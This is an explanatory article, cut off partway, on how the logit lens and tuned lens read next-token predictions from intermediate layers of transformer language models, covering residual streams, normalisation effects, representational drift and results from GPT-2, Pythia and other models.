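# How word predictions change from layer to layer inside a language model

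## Layers, word scores and three meanings of “gradual”

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard design. A transformer is a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom, each layer changes a set of vectors, and the model turns a vector into probabilities only after the last layer.

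The arithmetic also allows a researcher to apply that last step at every earlier layer. This produces a series of distributions over the vocabulary, in which “the” may give way to “Paris” partway through the model. The question of whether this change is gradual or abrupt has at least three meanings, because “gradual” may describe the vectors, the probabilities, or the code in which the vectors hold their information.

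### One pass through the model

Given the text “The capital of France is”, a language model splits it into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, which is a row in a table of learned vectors. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, an embedding has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, embeddings of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *VASAE* (2026). A larger model does not always have more layers, so a layer number such as 20 means little unless the model is known. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 80 layers for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 36 for the larger GPT-OSS 120B.

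The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position and to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer takes in the states at the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward sublayer works on one position at a time, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. For a state h entering a layer, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the computation as

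a = Attention(Norm(h)), then ĥ = h + a

m = FeedForward(Norm(ĥ)), then h′ = ĥ + m

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a sublayer uses it. Each layer changes the stream itself only by adding the vector a + m, so the state at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this fact. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

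After the last layer the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The product is one score per token, the logit z(v). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over all tokens w

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for “Paris” is 3 higher than the logit for “the”, “Paris” is e³ (about 20) times as likely, whatever the two logits are.

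### Why the content has to change

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, the same position has to yield the next token. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, gives the example “he walked the dog”. The model has to produce “dog” at the position of “the”, so the vector there starts out as “the” and ends up giving scores that favour “dog”.

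In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) followed this changeover in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model that uses the same table of vectors for embedding and unembedding. They looked up which token the state would decode to at each layer. In one Wikipedia passage, “chord” is followed by “into”. The state at “chord” decodes to “chord” up to layer 9, to “chords” at layer 10, to “itself” from layer 11 to 17, and to “into” from layer 18 on. Over 1,000 sequences, the average changeover came around layer 17, but it happened at different layers for different tokens in the same sentence, and some states never decoded to the word that followed. For example, the state at “musical”, just before “chord”, decodes to “instrument” in the top layers.

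In a model with separate tables for embedding and unembedding, decoding the vector at the bottom of the stack doesn't necessarily return the input token. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best such a model can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as “Obama” after “Barack”. Deeper models keep this direct path from embedding to output, and their layers have to supply whatever depends on context. For “The capital of France is”, the layers have to supply nearly all of the prediction, because the most common words after “is” are ones like “the”.

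A lens is any rule that turns an intermediate state into a distribution over the vocabulary, and that distribution is called a readout. The simplest lens is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an earlier state. Later layers do not receive the readout, and the model outputs only the distribution computed after the final layer, so a readout is not by itself a prediction the model has made.

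### Three claims and a two-token example

Someone who calls the passage through the layers gradual may mean that the vector moves by small steps, each layer shifting it by a small part of its length. Or the claim may concern the readout, which would come closer to the final distribution bit by bit instead of all at once. It may also concern coordinates: the direction that stands for “Paris” at layer 10 would still stand for it, more or less, at layer 11. (When such directions do wander with depth, the literature speaks of representational drift.)

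A toy model helps to distinguish these. It has a vocabulary of two tokens, a stream of two numbers and no normalisation. Its unembedding matrix leaves the two numbers unchanged, so they are the logits of “the” and “Paris”. The stream starts at (2, 0), and each of four layers adds (−0.5, 0.75).

Four measures describe what happens. Write P for the final distribution and Q for the readout at some layer.

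- KL divergence, the distance of the readout from the final distribution: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]
- Entropy, how widely the readout spreads its probability: H(Q) = −Σ Q(v) log Q(v)
- Token rank, the place of a token v in the order of probabilities: rank(v) = 1 + the number of tokens w with Q(w) > Q(v)
- Top-1 agreement: 1 if P and Q have the same most probable token, otherwise 0

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and its value can depend on which distribution comes first. Averaging top-1 agreement over many positions gives a percentage. The table uses natural logarithms.

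| Layers applied | Logits (“the”, “Paris”) | Probability of “Paris” | KL divergence | Entropy | Rank of “Paris” | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0.12 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.75) | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1.5) | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.5, 2.25) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 3) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |

The vector moves in a straight line by equal steps, but softmax makes the probability of "Paris" follow an S-shaped curve. The second layer adds 0.30 to that probability and the fourth adds only 0.10. KL divergence falls at every layer, with half of the total fall in the first. Entropy rises before it falls, so anyone who measured progress by falling entropy would conclude that the first two layers were a step backwards. The top token changes only once, between the first layer and the second. A plot of top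 tokens would therefore show a sudden change, even though the vector moves steadily.

### Why one kind of “gradual” does not bring the others

In the toy model all three claims hold reasonably well. Small alterations break them one at a time.

If we multiply the unembedding matrix by 20 and leave the five states unchanged, the lead of “Paris” over “the” becomes −40, −15, 10, 35, 60. The probability of “Paris” then rises from under one in a million to over 0.9999 in a single layer. Even steps in the vector therefore don't guarantee a smooth change in probability.

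Small steps do not guarantee stable coordinates either. Suppose every state contains a constant part 100 units long, identical for all texts, and a part one unit long that holds the information about the city. A layer that moves this one unit from one coordinate to another changes the whole vector by √2 units, or about 1.4 per cent of its length. Despite this small change, a decoder that relies on the old coordinate would no longer find the information about the city.

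For the reverse case, suppose the first three layers of the toy model add nothing and the fourth adds (−2, 3). The vector's first number stands for “the” and its second for “Paris” at every layer, so the code never changes, but the vector and the readout both jump at the last layer.

A smooth readout guarantees very little about how the state changes. The state can have extra coordinates that the unembedding matrix multiplies by zero, and one of them can hold the country the sentence is about. A layer can then move that information from the third coordinate to the fourth in an arbitrarily large jump without affecting the rise of “Paris” through 0.12, 0.32 and 0.62.

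Real models have something similar to the toy model's ignored coordinate. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 maps 768 numbers to 50,257 scores, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that it barely responds to about a dozen of the 768 independent directions. A class of neurons with large output weights writes almost exclusively into those directions. These neurons can still affect the output because GPT-2, unlike the toy model, has a final normalisation step. Suppose such a step scales every state to length 3. The state (0, 3, 0), with an ignored third coordinate, gives “Paris” a probability of 0.95. Adding 4 to the third coordinate increases the length to 5, and scaling it back to 3 shrinks the logit of “Paris” to 1.8 and its probability to 0.86. The ranking stays the same, but the confidence falls. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025)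 supports this account by reporting that removing the same neurons makes almost no difference in versions of GPT-2 without normalisation. The account also means that entropy can change in practice while rank does not, so a result about one should not be treated as a result about the other.

In large models too, the readout can move toward its final form while the layers' contributions are small. Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream, ‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖, in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio stays high through the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle, and grows again only in the last few layers. The KL divergence between the logit lens readout and the final distribution starts to fall at about the same depth as the ratio. The measurements use ten maths word problems, which is weak evidence for the exact depth, although the researchers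 repeat the main results on other Llama and Qwen models in the appendix.

Small relative steps probably deserve less weight than they tend to get, since much of the effect comes simply from adding vectors. If 32 layers each add a vector of the same length at right angles to everything before it, the sums after 31 and after 32 layers still have a cosine similarity of √(31/32), or 0.98. The right angles are plausible, because Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found updates nearly perpendicular to the stream throughout eight models. Each perpendicular update also lengthens the stream (*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, 2026), so an update of constant size has a smaller relative effect in later layers.

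Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, condense the similarity between all pairs of layers into one number, the “effective depth”. It equals the number of layers L if the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. If the layers add equally large, unrelated updates, the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers. Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured fell below even that value, largely because the updates of different layers are correlated. They warn against concluding that the layers do nothing, which seems right, since even unrelated updates would score below 2.

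Their similarity measure gives a perfect score to two layers when one is a rotated copy of the other, so it cannot detect a rotation of the coordinates. This matters because the axes of the stream have no built-in meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without altering the model's behaviour. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measure to the directions that stand for vocabulary tokens at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arrangement of these directions changes mostly within the first four layers and then holds until near the end. This is evidence that the tokens keep their positions relative to one another through the middle of the network, but the measure cannot show whether the whole arrangement rotates.

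The choice of coordinates can greatly affect the readout. Lombardo and colleagues decoded the same states from eight models in two ways, once with the logit lens and once with a map trained separately for each layer to match the model's final output. With the trained maps, the token the model finally predicts already ranks first at between a fifth and a third of positions after the first layer, and this share rises steadily in later layers. With the logit lens, the share is about 1 per cent in the early layers and at most 10 per cent through the long middle stretch, and it reaches 30 to 50 per cent only in about the last fifth of the network. The same vectors therefore look as if they change gradually under the trained maps and abruptly under the logit lens. Choosing between these pictures requires knowing whether the trained maps only correct for a change of coordinates or also do some of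 the predicting.

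## Reading intermediate layers with the model's own output matrix

The logit lens needs no training and no data beyond the text under study. For a state h after layer ℓ, the formula is

LogitLens(h) = W · Norm(h)

where Norm is the model's final normalisation and W is its unembedding matrix. In practice a researcher runs the model once on a text, saves the state at every layer and token position, and applies the formula to each saved state. The usual display is a grid with the tokens along one side and the layers along the other, and each cell shows the top token of one readout.

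Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula from the fact that layers only add to the stream. If F(k) is what layer k adds and L is the last layer, then

final logits = W · Norm(h + F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L))

The logit lens sets every F term to zero, so a readout is what the model would output if all the layers above ℓ were deleted. Ordinary training does not optimize the output of this shortened model, so a readout is not guaranteed to make sense.

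The equivalence holds for the design described in the previous section, where the model normalises a copy of the state before each sublayer rather than the stream itself. Some older designs normalise the stream after each addition, so a later layer alters the state even when it adds nothing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess network of this type. Its version of the lens sets the later sublayers' outputs to zero but keeps their normalisation steps.

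*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) treats the logit lens as one of a family of lenses that multiply the hidden state by a matrix, add a vector, and then decode the result with the model's own final steps. In the logit lens, the matrix is the identity and the vector is zero, which amounts to assuming that every layer already uses the last layer's coordinates.

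### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist named the method in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, and applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per state. The main test text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

From the lowest layers to the highest, the readouts tended to go from nonsense to shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register) and then to better guesses, though not every position showed all of these phases. After “We train GPT-3, an aut”, an earlier layer's top token was “oreceptor”, which would make “autoreceptor”, and later layers had the correct “oregressive”. The readouts converged on the model's final output even when it was wrong. After “model with 175”, the top token was first “million” and then a comma, whereas the abstract continues with “billion”.

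Two other plots covered more than the top token. One showed the rank of the model's final choice in each layer's readout. In most cases this rank had improved greatly by the middle layers, even where another token still came first. The other showed the KL divergence between the final distribution and each readout, which fell smoothly after the first layer.

The post shows plots for a handful of passages but no averages. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports averages for a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. The top token of the logit lens readout is correct at 0.7 per cent of positions for the embedding, 8.6 per cent after six layers, 22.7 per cent after nine and 39.0 per cent after all twelve. The improvement is gradual but uneven, with about four fifths of it coming in the upper half of that model.

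After the first layer, the readouts almost never looked like the input token. This surprised nostalgebraist most, because one would expect the readouts to shift gradually from the current token to the next one. By KL divergence, the state after one layer was already closer to the output 47 layers later than to the input. The post tentatively suggests that GPT-2 immediately converts each token into a prediction, then refines it in the remaining layers.

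A reader of the post objected that KL divergence is not a distance, which explains a good part of the effect. The readout of the bare embedding puts almost all its probability on the input token and nearly zero on the tokens that are most likely in the final distribution, so its KL divergence from that distribution is well above 30. A readout that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,257). A first layer could therefore produce a huge drop just by erasing the input token, without contributing anything about the next word.

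In response, nostalgebraist compared the readouts with the input instead. The jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, compared with an average of about 25,000 for a random token. A rare word, "plasma", kept a very good rank. The ranks of three commas in one passage changed very differently across layers, so the context matters as well as the token. The input token seems to drop from the top of GPT-2's readouts immediately without the model discarding it.

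### Why the output matrix works on earlier layers at all

A model could perform exactly GPT-2's computation and still give meaningless readouts. As nostalgebraist pointed out, each layer might rotate the vector before doing anything else, which would preserve all the information but stop the vector from matching the unembedding matrix.

The post offers two reasons why this does not happen. First, each layer adds its output to the stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless a layer's output changes them. Second, weight decay penalises the squares of the weights during training, which should favour many small changes over one large one. If the penalty is 1 when a single layer makes a change of size 1, the total is only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 when ten layers each make a tenth of that change.

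This account predicts smooth change throughout, but nostalgebraist conceded that it does not explain the jump at the first layer. One commenter proposed that the largest improvement should come at the first layer because the embedding can reflect only a single word, while the first layer adds all the preceding context. That plausibly explains the better prediction, but not why the current token has to vanish from the readout.

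Another commenter suggested that the input might survive in directions that matter little to the output. nostalgebraist thought this unlikely, because a model that has to represent 50,000 tokens with 1,600 numbers has few directions to spare. As noted earlier, GPT-2 small does have such directions, but only a dozen, which is too few to store much about the input tokens.

Commenters also pointed to an earlier paper, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which had applied BERT's output layer to all its hidden layers a few months before the post. BERT learns to restore words masked out of a sentence, so its target at each position is the word at that position, not the next one. Given complete sentences, the output layer recovered more than 80 per cent of the input tokens from the intermediate layers of every model tested except BERT-large.

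That exception led Kao and colleagues to doubt that the architecture alone explains the result. BERT-base and BERT-large both add each layer's output to the residual stream and normalise it, but the output layer can recover very different amounts of the sentence from their early layers. Residual addition probably makes shared coordinates easy to learn but does not guarantee them, and the failures described below also suggest this.

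### From the current token to the next one

Gemma-2-2B shows the gradual shift from the current token to the next one that nostalgebraist expected but did not find in GPT-2. Lys and colleagues counted how often the five highest-ranked tokens of a readout included the current token, and how often they included the token that follows it in the text. They put the average changeover at around layer 17 of 26.

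Between the layers that decode to the current token and those that decode to the next token, many states decode to neither. In the passage about the chord, the state at “into” decodes to “AddTagHelper” at layer 11 and the state at “of” decodes to “BoxDecoration”. Both are names from programming code and have no connection to the sentence.

Lys and colleagues conclude that there is “no sharply defined layer” at which the shift occurs, partly because it occurs at different layers for different positions. The state at “musical” still decodes to its own token at layer 20, long after the state at “chord” has changed. An average over such positions would slope gently even if each one changed within a single layer, so the average curve doesn't show how abrupt the individual changes are.

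The top-five criterion also imposes a threshold. To avoid it, the same researchers projected each state onto the line from the current token's vector (position 0) to the next token's vector (position 1). The mean position on this line also moves from the input side to the output side in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, at a different depth in each model. All of these measures use the token that actually follows in the text. If the model finally predicts "instrument" after "musical" but the text has "chord", the state counts as a miss even though it moved toward a prediction long before.

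Whether the logit lens can show the input token depends on whether the model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Write e(t) for the embedding of token t and u(v) for the row of the unembedding matrix that scores token v. Before the first layer, and ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives token v the score e(t) · u(v). In a model with tied embeddings, the two matrices are the same, so the score is e(t) · e(v). This is usually highest for v = t, because a vector aligns best with itself. In an untied model, the matrices are separate, and nothing in the formula favours the current token.

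Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared the embedding and unembedding tables in an untied version of OLMo-1B, where the two are separate. The mean cosine similarity between a token's embedding and its unembedding row is 0.012, which is nearly a right angle. It rises only to 0.574 after the best linear map from one table to the other. So if the current token is missing from an untied model's early readouts, that isn't evidence that the state has lost it. A fair test would compare the state with the embedding table instead.

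GPT-2, Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 models tie their input and output embedding tables, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models keep them separate. Since GPT-2 and Gemma both tie their tables, tying cannot explain why the current token disappears from the top predictions after one layer in GPT-2 but remains the top prediction for many layers in Gemma-2-2B.

A tied table, which is used for both input and output, is also biased toward its output role. When Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, the shared table resembled the untied model's output table (0.719 after linear alignment) more than its input table (0.525). They attribute this to the start of training, when the output layer's corrections to the shared table are much larger than the input layer's.

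### Models in which the readouts are implausible

Had nostalgebraist started with another model, the idea might not have caught on. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model built in imitation of GPT-3, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable readouts before layer 21. This was with an improved version of the lens that nostalgebraist had devised in 2021 for exactly these models. It keeps the last layer and skips only the ones in between:

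W · Norm(h + F(L)), with F(L) computed from h

GPT-Neo-2.7B has tied embeddings, so a shared table does not guarantee readable layers either.

The method fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model. The top token is often the current input token in more than half of the layers. These readouts are legible but don't predict the next token, and a plot of top tokens would show a long flat stretch followed by a late jump. The early disappearance of the input therefore seems to be a property of GPT-2, not of transformers in general.

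Even plausible readouts can systematically favor certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged one layer's readouts over many positions, did the same for the final distributions, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. The averages could still agree if the layer were merely uncertain about each next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they differ by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically gives a token between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the average probability that the full model gives it. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on this measure.

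The toy model from the previous section shows how such a bias can arise. Each of its layers adds (−0.5, 0.75) regardless of the text. Someone who knows this can work out from the first state that the model will predict “Paris”, but the logit lens replaces the remaining additions with zero, so its prediction is “the”. Real layers also add vectors whose average is not zero. The lens omits this constant part along with everything else the remaining layers add, even though later layers can come to rely on it.

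The bias complicates reading a trajectory as a sequence of beliefs. A reasoner who updates on evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next update, because if they could, they would already have made it. But anyone who knows which tokens the logit lens underrates at a layer can predict that their probabilities will rise. Some of the change from layer to layer is therefore the lens's error shrinking, which would happen even if the layers contributed nothing specific to the text.

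### What the final normalisation does to a readout

The final normalisation step was trained on final states, and the lens applies it to states of quite different lengths. In GPT-2 this step is LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean μ of the state's numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each number by a learned weight γ and adds a learned constant β. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) writes out what this means for two competing tokens. With w for the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix, the gap between their logits is

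gap = N(h) / σ(h) + c

where N(h) = (γ ⊙ (h − μ)) · w and c = β · w. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication number by number. N depends on how far the state points toward one token and away from the other, σ on the overall size of the state, and c is the same for every text.

In the earlier example, the ignored third coordinate increases σ but leaves N unchanged, which lowers the confidence in “Paris”. If a later layer cancels the vector that increased σ, confidence rises again without any new evidence. When c is not zero and σ is large enough, c dominates and can reverse the order of the tokens.

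Readouts from early layers are prone to the opposite error, overstating the support for a word. According to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, the length of the state in the largest GPT-2 grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, or a factor of 8 over 48 layers. Suppose a layer has added a vector that favours “Paris” by layer 12, and later layers leave it unchanged. A readout at layer 12 gives that vector almost five times the weight it will have in the final logits (1.045 to the power 36 is 4.9), because the state is still short. The readout can then give “Paris” a higher probability than this contribution warrants.

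The same post tentatively suggests that the growth occurs because normalisation makes it hard for a layer to cancel what is already in the stream but easy to outweigh it by adding something slightly larger. If so, an embedding could remain in the state almost unchanged and still fall in the ranking.

Researchers can separate the effect of size from that of direction by freezing σ. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* set single neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small to their average activity, once with σ free to respond and once with σ fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing σ made no significant difference to the model's loss. For the six neurons suspected of regulating confidence, it made a large difference, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained. The choice of σ also matters when comparing confidence across layers. Dividing all states by the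 final state's σ shows how much each would contribute to the actual output, while dividing each by its own σ, as the logit lens does, mixes that contribution with the length of the state.

### An unreadable layer need not be an empty one

A model may already have computed something useful at layers where the readout shows only nonsense tokens. In nostalgebraist's test, the text has a sentence about how people sometimes use “plasma” to mean a state of matter, followed by one that begins “Other times, when people say plasma”. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second “plasma”, but the word ranks poorly in the readout until the very last layers, where it reaches the top. The model has access to the text only through its states, so whatever the last layers used to produce the word must have been present in the layers below, at this position or an earlier one, in a form that the lens did not show as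 a leading candidate.

Direct interventions support the same point. *MicroLens* (2026) examines prompts in which a model has to get from a city, such as Dallas, to its state and then to that state's capital. At the position of “Dallas”, the logit lens shows “Texas” only in late layers. Replacing the hidden state there with one from another city changes the answer at any layer up to 24, but has no effect from layer 25 on. The Jacobian lens, which also accounts for what a hidden state passes on to later positions, shows “Texas” while the model is still computing the answer.

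A readable token can also mislead. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the layer 20 readout at the word “Tower” in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks “France” first and “Paris” third. Copying that state into a run on “The Colosseum is in the city of” changes the model's next token from “Rome” to “Paris”, not to “France”. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which uses the logit lens on models that apply the same layers repeatedly, treats a readable token as evidence of what a state represents and tests separately whether the model uses that information.

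In GPT-Neo-2.7B, applying the unembedding matrix directly to hidden states below layer 21 produces nonsense, at least partly because of the decoding method. When Belrose and colleagues passed the same states through a trained map before applying the matrix, a method called the tuned lens, they got plausible next tokens.

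## Representations that change coordinates, and the tuned lens

A trained map could make the lower layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B readable in two ways. The states may already hold plausible next tokens in coordinates that don't match the unembedding matrix, in which case the map only has to translate. Or the map may do some of the predicting itself. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to translate, and they call its trained maps "translators".

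### Evidence that the coordinates drift

The translator view assumes representational drift: the directions that encode the same information change with depth. To look for drift, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the states at each layer. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix measures how the i-th and j-th numbers of the state vary together across many token positions. They compared the matrices C and D of two layers with

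similarity(C, D) = Σ C(i, j) · D(i, j) / (‖C‖ ‖D‖)

The result is 1 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, and 0 if one layer's states vary only in their first number and another's only in their second. This measure can therefore change when the coordinates are rotated, unlike the similarity measure that Gahtan and colleagues used.

In Pythia 12B, an open research model, two numbers in the state have such large variance from layer 4 on that they dominate comparisons between layers. When the researchers removed them, similarity fell smoothly with the distance between layers. The final layer's covariance often differs sharply from those of the layers just below it, which may be why a matrix trained on final states decodes earlier ones poorly.

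Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, repeated the comparison on smaller models and found less even results. In Pythia 1B, the embeddings do not resemble any later layer, and the layers above them form blocks with similar covariance. They also fitted a linear map from each layer's states to the final layer's and measured the map's rotation by the median angle of its eigenvalues. In GPT-2 large, the median rotation from the embeddings to the final states is 70.5 degrees. After one layer, the rotation to the final states falls to 46.3 degrees, while the rotation back to the embeddings rises from 0 to 56.2 degrees. This matches the jump that nostalgebraist saw after the first layer of GPT-2.

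Covariances are indirect evidence, though. They change when a layer adds new information, even if the old information stays where it was. They can also stay the same when the encoding changes. For example, if all the numbers in a state vary equally and independently, a rotation has no effect on the covariance matrix. The tuned lens allows a more direct test, which is to check whether a decoder that works at one layer also works at another.

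Drift is also separate from the logit lens's bias toward certain tokens, since a constant offset can cause that bias without any rotation. The tuned lens has one component to correct drift and another to correct the bias.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The logit lens puts zero in place of F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L), the sum of what the layers above ℓ would add to the state h. Belrose and colleagues first replace zero with a constant vector b, learned separately for each layer:

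W · Norm(h + b)

In the two-token toy model, each of the four layers adds (−0.5, 0.75), so adding b = (−2, 3) at the bottom of the stack turns the starting state (2, 0) into the final state (0, 3). The readout then gives “Paris” its final probability of 0.95 before any layer has run. This removes the bias, but it also hides how the four layers change the prediction.

A constant cannot correct for rotated coordinates. If an early layer kept the score for “Paris” in the first number and the score for “the” in the second, the lens would have to swap them, which takes a matrix. Adding a matrix A for each layer gives the tuned lens:

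TunedLens(h) = W · Norm(A h + b)

Writing A as I + M, where I is the identity matrix, shows what the lens does to the missing layers:

A h + b = h + (M h + b)

The bracket is a linear function of the current state plus a constant. The tuned lens uses it in place of F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L), which is everything the later layers would have added. This operation can be described either as translating the state or as approximating the rest of the model.

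To train the lens, the researchers run the model on ordinary text and record its final distribution P at each position. They then adjust A and b to minimise the average of

KL(P ‖ Q), where Q is the lens's readout at the same position

The model's own weights stay frozen, including the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. Each map starts as the identity with b set to zero, so training begins from the logit lens.

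The map is trained to match the model's output, not the next token in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the map for learning things about language that the model has not learned. Training does still reward the map for predicting the effect of the later layers.

Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens, and a full set of maps takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. For GPT-2 small, A has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000 per layer, whereas a new unembedding matrix for each layer would need 38.6 million. The researchers also tried learning new unembedding matrices, but these needed more training and often gave worse predictions. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA.

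Din and colleagues (2023) developed a method similar to the tuned lens at about the same time. As Lombardo and colleagues describe it, the method learns linear maps that take a state directly from one layer to a later one, which need not be the last. The maps that Chang and Bergen used to measure rotation have the same form. They are fitted to reproduce the final state, including parts that hardly affect the output, while the tuned lens is trained only to reproduce the final probabilities.

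### What the trained maps recover

Belrose and colleagues evaluated both lenses by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a readout assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 is about the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. On 16.4 million tokens of held-out text, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model with the same design. Its perplexity fell from layer to layer toward that of the full model. The tuned lens also had far less bias than the logit lens, and its perplexity curves varied less between models.

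The results were similar for GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT. For BLOOM, where the logit lens often returns the input token, the researchers compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with and without the model's last layer in the readout. The tuned lens was better both times, so the trained map still helps when the last layer is kept, as in nostalgebraist's extended lens.

The tuned lens starts as the logit lens and is then trained to match the final output, so its better perplexity is expected. The result shows that a linear map can extract a good prediction from a middle layer, but not whether the layer already contained that prediction or only information from which it could be computed.

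Belrose and colleagues applied the map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to the states of another and measured how much the loss increased. The increase was small for nearby layers and larger where the two layers' covariances were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). A decoder thus remains usable for a few layers and gradually becomes less accurate, which is good evidence for slow drift. Transfer also works less well from layers that have the two high-variance numbers to layers that lack them than in the reverse direction.

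### Directions that matter to the lens and to the model

A trained decoder can rely on features that the model never uses. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that take both images and text whether a certain object was in a picture, and tracked the tuned lens scores for "yes" and "no" across the layers. Classifiers given only these scores could recover much about properties that the question did not mention. The researchers point out that a probe measures whether information is available in a state, not whether the model uses it.

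Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model uses the directions that the tuned lens relies on by erasing them. They searched for the direction in the state whose removal changes the tuned lens readout most, then for the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with the average over many texts. They didn't set the component to zero because a later layer may depend on a component that is large but constant. Zeroing it would then disrupt the model even if it carried no information about the text.

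They then erased the same directions from the model's states at that layer and let the remaining layers run normally. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's final output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. The model was somewhat sensitive to directions that hardly affected the lens, so the lens misses part of what the model uses.

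Two effects can be equally large and still favour different words. In another test on Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at a layer and, one position at a time, replaced the state's content along them with content from a random other text. They compared the resulting change in the lens's log probabilities with the change in the model's. The two changes were more similar in direction at later layers, and they matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

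These tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends mainly on features irrelevant to the model. They are weaker evidence on whether a prediction already exists at an early layer. Suppose a lens at an early layer uses only the identity of the current token to predict what usually follows it. Erasing that identity would ruin both the lens's prediction and the model's output, because the later layers also depend on it. The correlation would be high even though no layer had yet predicted anything. The weaker agreement at early layers in the replacement test is compatible with this possibility.

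### Readout subspaces in eight models

Lombardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, then studied the maps the lenses had learned. At each layer, the lens adds a correction matrix M to the identity. A singular value decomposition of M gives perpendicular input directions, each with a factor that measures how strongly M acts along it. The k directions with the largest factors span what the researchers call the layer's predictive readout subspace. They mainly set k to 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the state's length. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose states have 1,536 numbers, 10 per cent is about 154 directions.

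They compared the subspaces of neighbouring layers through principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and the procedure continues until there are k angles. The similarity is the average of their cosines:

similarity = (1/k) · (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ)

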